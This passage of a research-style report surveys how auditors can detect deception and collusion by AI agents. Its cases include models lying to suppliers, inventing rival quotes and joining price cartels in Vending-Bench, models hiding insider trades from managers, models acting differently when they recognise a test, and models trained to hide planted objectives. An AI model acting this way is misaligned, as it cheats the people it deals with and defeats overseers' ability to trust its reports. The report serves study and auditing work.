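An auditor may also want to know how much an agent earns by lying. The best comparison is between the agent and the same model with a filter that blocks its false statements, because a different model might be better or worse at bargaining. If an agent selling a bicycle gets 85 dollars on average without the filter and 79 with it, lying earns it about 6 dollars a sale.

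Without this comparison, it is hard to tell whether lying gets an agent a better deal. When sellers run by Claude Opus 4.7 knew both sides' limits and the buyers knew only a range for the seller's, the sellers misled the buyers but got 28% of the surplus. They got 44% when the buyers knew both limits too. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the dishonesty produced no gains. That is plausible, but the sellers might have got even less if they had been honest.

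The researchers also report that the more and less honest models had almost the same average earnings. We can learn very little from this, because each model bargained with a copy of itself and the average covers both sides. The buyer lost whatever the seller gained, so any model that nearly always made a deal had to average about half the surplus.

### Asking the person who lost

After the negotiation, the auditor can interview the side that did worse, but Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* shows why this can fail. For a week in December 2025, Anthropic's Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of the company's employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 people took part, each with a budget of 100 dollars. Erdogan and colleagues report that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than 4,000 dollars, and that the participants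 then exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, according to Claw Times. Every agent in two of them used Claude Opus 4.5, while each person in the other two had an even chance of getting a weaker model instead. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* identifies the weaker model as Claude Haiku, and reports that Opus earned sellers $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average deal's value, which was about $22. People with weaker agents didn't notice that they were doing worse.

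The experiment shows that a customer's satisfaction is poor evidence of a good deal, though getting a better price isn't evidence that Opus deceived anyone. The interview would be more useful if the auditor first asked what the buyer believed about the bicycle and the rival offer, then revealed the truth and asked whether they would still have paid 95 dollars. If the losing side is another agent, the auditor can ask what it believed, but only the person it represents can say whether the deal was acceptable.

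### Agents trained to get better deals

Researchers noticed deceptive bargaining long before today's models. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to divide books, hats and balls, which were worth different numbers of points to each side. Some agents feigned interest in an item worth nothing to them so they could later give it up as a "compromise". The researchers had not programmed this tactic, but they could recognise it because they had set the point values themselves.

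Training on approval can have a similar effect without bargaining. In the sales part of El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain*, models wrote pitches from product descriptions, and simulated customers chose between them. Checking each pitch against its description is a planted-fact test. Deceptive marketing rose 14% relative to its level before training, which could mean an increase from 10 deceptive pitches in 100 to about 11. El and Zou also trained models to win votes, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation.

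Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit from bargaining. As a buyer, it moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35 points. As a seller, it moved the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. With one method, the average price ended up above the buyer's reservation value, the most the buyer could pay without losing money, so the buyer lost money on average by trading.

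After one model was trained to play both roles, its messages stayed as bland as before, but its offers went past the other side's limit. An auditor who checked only statements could have passed this agent. Auditors therefore also need to count the deals that leave one side worse off than no deal, which requires knowing both sides' reservation values.

### A year of running a vending machine

Some misconduct appears only when an agent deals with the same people for months, so a single negotiation is too short to reveal it. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, describes a longer test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model is scored on its final bank balance and is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise it. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

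Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the figure. This rule should produce few false accusations, but it will miss lies that meet neither condition. The table gives the scores and some of the conduct reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Each model started with 500 dollars.

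| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

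The model that earned the most never lied, so deception isn't necessary for a high score. The vending-machine simulation by Li, Acquisti and colleagues, described earlier, also provided evidence for this.

Some of the lies did get the agents lower prices, however. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. Claude World describes an earlier case in which Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it bought from no one else, although it had ordered from competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 also invented a competing quote, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

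An agent may also lie when it promises to collude. In a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then charged $2.14. An auditor who looked only at prices would see what looked much like a working cartel, and would have to read the messages to learn that Sol had also cheated the other members.

### Simulated shops with dishonest sellers

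When agents sell goods of different quality, the auditor can count lies without reading any messages. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a market in which sellers choose both a product's real quality and its advertised quality. An honest seller earns $4 on a good product and $1 on a poor one. A seller who advertises a poor product as good earns $6, and the buyer loses $4.

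In one version of the market, only public ratings discouraged cheating. In the other, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with an 8-dollar deposit, which they lost if the buyer challenged the claim and it proved false. If buyers challenge a fraction q of false claims, a cheating seller who posts the deposit earns

$$6 - 8q$$

dollars on average. That is less than the 4 dollars from honest trade whenever buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

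Deposits reduced sales of misdescribed goods from 45.8 to 14.0 per run while total sales rose from 357 to 462, so the dishonest share fell from about 13% to 3%. But when the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war, deposits made little difference, reducing dishonest sales from 9.8 to 8.0. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and every agent used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

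When asked about their plans, all the sellers in the market without deposits said they planned to cheat near the end, when bad ratings would no longer reduce their future sales. An auditor who watched only the early rounds could have missed this.

### Is bluffing deception?

Suppose the bicycle seller says "I can't go below 90" when it would accept 60. This is false, but many people consider it an ordinary part of haggling. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to others, but under a comment on the rules, statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. Inventing a rival offer is legally riskier. In 1952, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly done this to get a higher rent.

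Rules for businesses that deal with consumers are often stricter. EU law, for example, bans traders from falsely stating that a product will be available for only a very limited time. Silence about a defect is harder to judge, because the duty to reveal it depends on the goods, the seller and the country.

Albert Carr's 1968 essay *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* defended bluffing in business by comparing it to poker, where players expect it and nobody thinks worse of them for it. Some critics of the Vending-Bench reports similarly argue that businesspeople bluff every day, and that a model told to do whatever it takes in a simulation is only playing the game. But shoppers who message a store's agent may not know they are in a game. One model may also handle millions of negotiations, so a lie that works can affect far more people than one salesperson's lies would.

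The best argument for letting agents bluff is that an honest agent could put its user at a disadvantage against a dishonest one. However, an honest agent doesn't have to reveal its limit. It can decline to discuss it, as long as it always declines. If it declined only when its position was weak, the other side could infer the weakness. GPT-6 Astra's result suggests that an honest agent need not do much worse, though one model in one simulation isn't enough to establish this.

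A sensible rule would let agents stay silent about their limits but forbid false statements about goods, rival offers and past prices. Whether agents may also misstate their limits is more disputable, so an audit should count those bluffs separately. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' honesty scores mainly measure claims about these limits, called reservation values. A low score may reflect conduct that the law allows, so it is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than an invented price quote.

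### Models that recognise a test

Staged negotiations are less useful if the model realises that they are staged. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in Chinese, relays Andon Labs' account that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details from its paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected that this was staged, and it treated customer complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it finished 12th.

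A model that recognises a test could behave better or worse than it would in a real business. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* explains that a model can excuse bad behaviour if it thinks no real people are affected. But Claude Opus 4.8 also considered what punishments the simulation might contain, and it declined to collude partly because collusion was "probably against the rules". It might therefore be less careful where it expected no punishment.

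The problem seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

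An auditor can try to measure how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour by telling the model in half the runs that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this comparison on an artificial task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one sentence to say it was a test cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results very tentative, and the task wasn't a negotiation. The method can also miss the effect if a model recognises the test without being told, because it may then behave the same in both halves.

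### What transcripts of real purchases could add

Transcripts from deployed shopping agents would show how the agents behave when real money is at stake. They could also reveal tactics that auditors had not thought to test for, and show whether the lies seen in staged negotiations are common in practice.

The auditor would lose some control, because nobody has set the reservation values or planted the facts. But an agent's instructions may contain its user's limit, as in Erdogan and colleagues' example of a buyer who hopes to pay 500 dollars but would pay 1,000 if necessary. An auditor could then see whether the agent kept the limit private, whether it overpaid, and whether a seller's agent raised its price after learning the limit. The seller's own limit would usually remain unknown.

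An auditor could use other records instead of planted facts. A marketplace that stores every offer can check whether someone really offered 94 dollars, and returns data can help show whether a product matched its description. The auditor should still separate a false statement from any harm it caused. Li and colleagues, whose simulated token exchange appeared earlier, use three levels of evidence: a record of an attempt, a matching change in someone's balance, and a loss that the auditor can attribute to the scheme. A transcript alone usually provides only the lowest level, a record of an attempt.

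If deception is rare, the auditor would need a large sample of negotiations. If one negotiation in 1,000 contains an invented rival offer, even a random sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing none. The auditor should draw the sample, because an operator could leave out the worst conversations. Transcripts contain budgets, addresses and other private details, so the auditor may have to work inside the company or accept records with those details removed.

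Auditors could also use real conversations to make staged tests harder for the agent to recognise. They could take a real negotiation up to the point where a buyer asks about a defect, change the names and facts, and let a copy of the agent continue from there.

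## What reasoning traces and model internals add

A negotiation transcript contains what an agent told the other side, but not why. Many language models also write a reasoning trace, the text in which they work out what to do, and an auditor who reads it may learn things that no record of profit or engagement contains. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both refused to fix prices, and their refusals look the same in the accounts. Opus 4.8 refused partly for fear of punishment, as described earlier, whereas *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Sonnet 4.5 wrote that ethics mattered more than short-term gains.

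Traces can also show what a model had considered before it acted. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. It later moved towards similar coordination by proposing price floors and a division of products between sellers. Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote that it could skip paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. The accounts would show only an unpaid customer, but the trace gives the auditor a reason to check whether the model pays customers it identifies as real.

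### A trading model that hid an insider tip

In the best-known early example, from 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated company. The model received an inside tip, traded on it and left the tip out of its report to its manager. Shkolnikov points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) that the prompt did not tell the model to lie.

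*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with seven newer models whose weights anyone can download. In some runs, a single agent did everything. In others, one agent gathered information, a second recommended a trade, and a third made the decision and reported to management.

| | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% of runs | 68.2% of runs |
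| Traded, hid the reason and kept hiding it when asked directly | 31.0% of runs | 62.2% of runs |

About nine in ten of the agents and teams that used the tip then concealed it, so teams did worse mainly because they made the trade more often. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B wrote privately that it needed to "formulate a deceptive response", then told its manager that its algorithms had spotted market trends. Without the trace, the trade would look like a lucky purchase.

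Training on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, cut the teams' insider trading from 68% to 37% of runs and persistent deception from 62% to 30%. But about four in five of the teams that still used the tip hid it. These models are well behind the best commercial ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how those would behave.

Shkolnikov warns against reading a motive into such results. A program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it will trade and deny it a quarter of the time, though nothing in it aims to deceive. Shkolnikov suggests comparing how strongly a model favours two false statements: denying a trade it made, and admitting to a trade it didn't make. Only the denial protects its gains, so if the model favours only the denial, the benefit of misleading people is probably part of the reason.

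Shkolnikov also argues that the test can't show that the model developed a deceptive goal by itself, because the experimenters supplied the role and the pressure. This matters for laws that depend on intent, such as the American ban on spoofing, but less to an overseer who only wants the conduct to stop.

### Strategies that traces leave out

A trace may omit what drove a decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) cites the result that these models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. A shop's agent might raise a price because a customer's browsing history suggests wealth, but mention only the product's condition in its trace. Reading the trace wouldn't expose this, but the paired test described earlier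 would.

Lee and Park had nine language models set prices for 300 rounds in markets with two or three sellers. Another model listed the influences on prices and profits claimed in each trace, such as a rival's price. Lee and Park then used statistical tests to look for the actual influences in the price and profit data. The table gives some of the results. On the collusion index, 0 is again the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level. A match of 1 means the claimed and actual influences were identical.

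| Model | Collusion index, two sellers | Collusion index, three sellers | Match between claimed and actual influences, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

In the two-seller market, Sonnet 4.5 earned nearly monopoly profits, while Llama priced so badly that it earned far less than it would have under competition. The two models' reasoning traces matched their behaviour about equally well. GPT-5 described the influences on its prices most accurately and still earned more than a competitive seller would.

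Lee and Park's experiment supports the conclusion that accurate reasoning is no sign of competitive pricing. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring traces "cannot detect" collusion. Lee and Park didn't test a monitor that reads traces and flags suspicious ones, and they accept that a regulator could have identified coordination from the Claude models' reasoning, because those models openly stated their cooperative intentions.

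The comparison of stated and actual intentions is also rough. It counts a price as cooperative only if that price is above the rival's previous one, so two sellers that both hold the monopoly price count as neutral. The deviation tests also showed that high profits alone don't prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel.

### Plans that agents don't carry out

The opposite error is to mistake a written plan for a real one. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that divide up work, such as software jobs or hospital transfers, to get the best joint result. They gave two agents a private channel and compared the outcome with runs in which all the agents used a public one. They measured collusion both by whether the pair did better relative to the other agents and by a language model's rating, from 0 to 5, of how collusive the messages were.

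When nobody told the pair to collude, it gained an advantage with 11 of the 19 models tested, but the message score rose by a point or more with only two. A gain of any size counted as an advantage, and chance alone would produce one in about half the models, so this result may reflect chance rather than hidden collusion. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, 15 of the 19 models met the threshold on each measure, but models whose messages were more collusive didn't gain more. Agents often planned to collude and then chose actions that weren't collusive, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper".

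Agents may seriously intend to carry out a plan but fail because they lack the power. In the hospital simulation, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually got what they wanted, while groups of ordinary departments often failed because they had few options. An auditor who finds a failed plan should ask whether the agents could have carried it out, and whether they will soon have more power.

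These were messages between agents, but private notes can mislead in the same way. For example, pricing agents' notes threatened price wars that most of the agents never waged. Suppose 10 of 100 pricing agents would punish a rival's price cut. Six of those 10 write about doing so, but so do 18 of the 90 that never would. An auditor who relied on the traces would accuse 24 agents, 18 of them wrongly, and miss four that would punish a price cut.

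An auditor does better to use traces to decide where to test. Deviation tests on the 24 agents would clear most of the innocent ones. The auditor should also test some of the 76 that wrote nothing suspicious, although a random sample of 20 would have a 29% chance of missing all four silent punishers. Another option is to edit an agent's plans, as Fish and colleagues did in the experiment described earlier. If the agent's prices stay the same, the edited passage probably wasn't driving them.

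### Planting an objective and looking for it

Researchers test tools for finding hidden strategies by planting one and asking auditors to find it. These exercises, called auditing games, usually work like this:

1. The organisers train a model to behave in some hidden way, using conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or documents that describe it.
2. They train it not to admit the behaviour when someone asks.
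3. They check that it still behaves that way.
4. Auditors who don't know the secret investigate the model with an agreed set of tools.
5. The organisers compare the auditors' conclusions with what they planted.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Three of four auditing teams found this objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included searching the data, examining the internals and trying to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only query the model and failed to find the objective. This suggests that access matters, though with only one restricted team, the difference could also have been due to skill or luck. The experiment is unusually relevant to outcome-scored systems because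 the model was pursuing a high score instead of a good answer.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 such models, covering 14 behaviours each trained in four ways. An AI agent replaced the human auditors, so the researchers could repeat every investigation 16 times. The agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
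| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue outside a conversation | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that made the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many prewritten openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the internals meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

A model that has learned to hide something only when answering as an assistant may reveal it when made to continue a text or write the user's messages. A prewritten opening can also lead it into an answer it would otherwise avoid. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent made it write the user's side of conversations, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. These tools don't require access to the model's internals, but they do require more than an ordinary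 chat window.

Tools that read the internals helped less. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into components, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. Using one on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight, because components related to regulation stood out. But giving the model texts to continue raised it to 15. Changing the internals to encourage honesty made the agent less successful, because models then reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

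These figures may not carry over to real hidden strategies. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a hidden strategy would arise by itself. But the auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might use the tools better.

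None of the 56 models learned its behaviour by being rewarded for profit or engagement. The closest one steers conversations so that users become emotionally attached to it. The agent found this reliably through chat alone, because the behaviour appears in ordinary replies. A model that learned to seek engagement by trial and error might do this only with lonely users, which would be much harder to find. A better test for systems judged by outcomes would be to give auditors a model like the simulated therapist of Williams and colleagues, without telling them what to look for. That model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in a vulnerable 2% of users.

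### Systems that write no reasoning

Most recommenders and trading models take in numbers and put out numbers, so an auditor can't ask them for their reasons. An auditor can read a small Q-learning table cell by cell because each cell is labelled with a state and an action, but the weights of a large neural network have no such labels. The most direct alternative is to change one input and see whether the action changes.

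Tran and Yu trained a small language model to trade against copies of itself. In one market its profits were 1.15 times the competitive level, about what a cartel would earn. When they removed the rival, the model traded exactly as before, so it can't have been cooperating with the rival.

An auditor with a frozen copy of a recommender could give it the same viewing history twice, changing only the time from 3 p.m. to 3 a.m. If the share of betting videos rises from 4% to 15%, the time of day caused the rise. But a recommender may respond only to a combination, such as late viewing and several failed attempts to block betting videos. Auditors therefore need to vary whole histories as well as single inputs.

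Auditors can also search the internals for a sign that the system recognises vulnerable users. They compare two groups of users who watch similar amounts of betting, only one of which has tried to stop. For each user, they record the system's internal activity as a list of numbers, h. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, by finding weights w that make the weighted sum w·h high for people who have tried to stop and low for the others. If the probe also works on new users, the internals contain information that distinguishes the two groups.

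The recommender may still make no use of it. To find out, the auditor removes the signal and lets the system continue from the altered numbers:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then h′ is (1, −1), and the weighted sum falls from 4 to 0. If the people who had tried to stop now get fewer betting videos, while everyone else's recommendations barely change, that would be good evidence that the system had been using the signal to show them more betting videos.

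The same method could show whether a pricing model can identify a particular rival. If removing the identifying signal makes the model undercut that rival, the signal had probably been keeping its prices higher. A negative result is less informative, because the model may store the same information in several places. The auditor also has to guess which trait to look for and, if the audit involves real users, obtain sensitive facts about them.

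### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Probes and altered copies require the operator's cooperation, and even queries to a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before releasing it. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring, which outsiders can't see, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

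AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal models and their raw reasoning traces. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a METR team. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

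*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. Anthropic's explanation is that some of the evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Redactions had already affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

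Anthropic had the right to veto material in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but removed nothing. However, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and assessors with more access see more that the company wants to keep secret.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot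 with OpenAI* describes the work closest to this field's concerns, a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

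These arrangements give assessors access to the companies that build the models, not to the businesses that use them to set prices or negotiate. A retailer writes its own instructions for a pricing agent, and in Tran and Yu's experiments one sentence in the prompt determined whether GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. An assessor at OpenAI would not normally see that sentence, so an overseer would need access to the retailer too.
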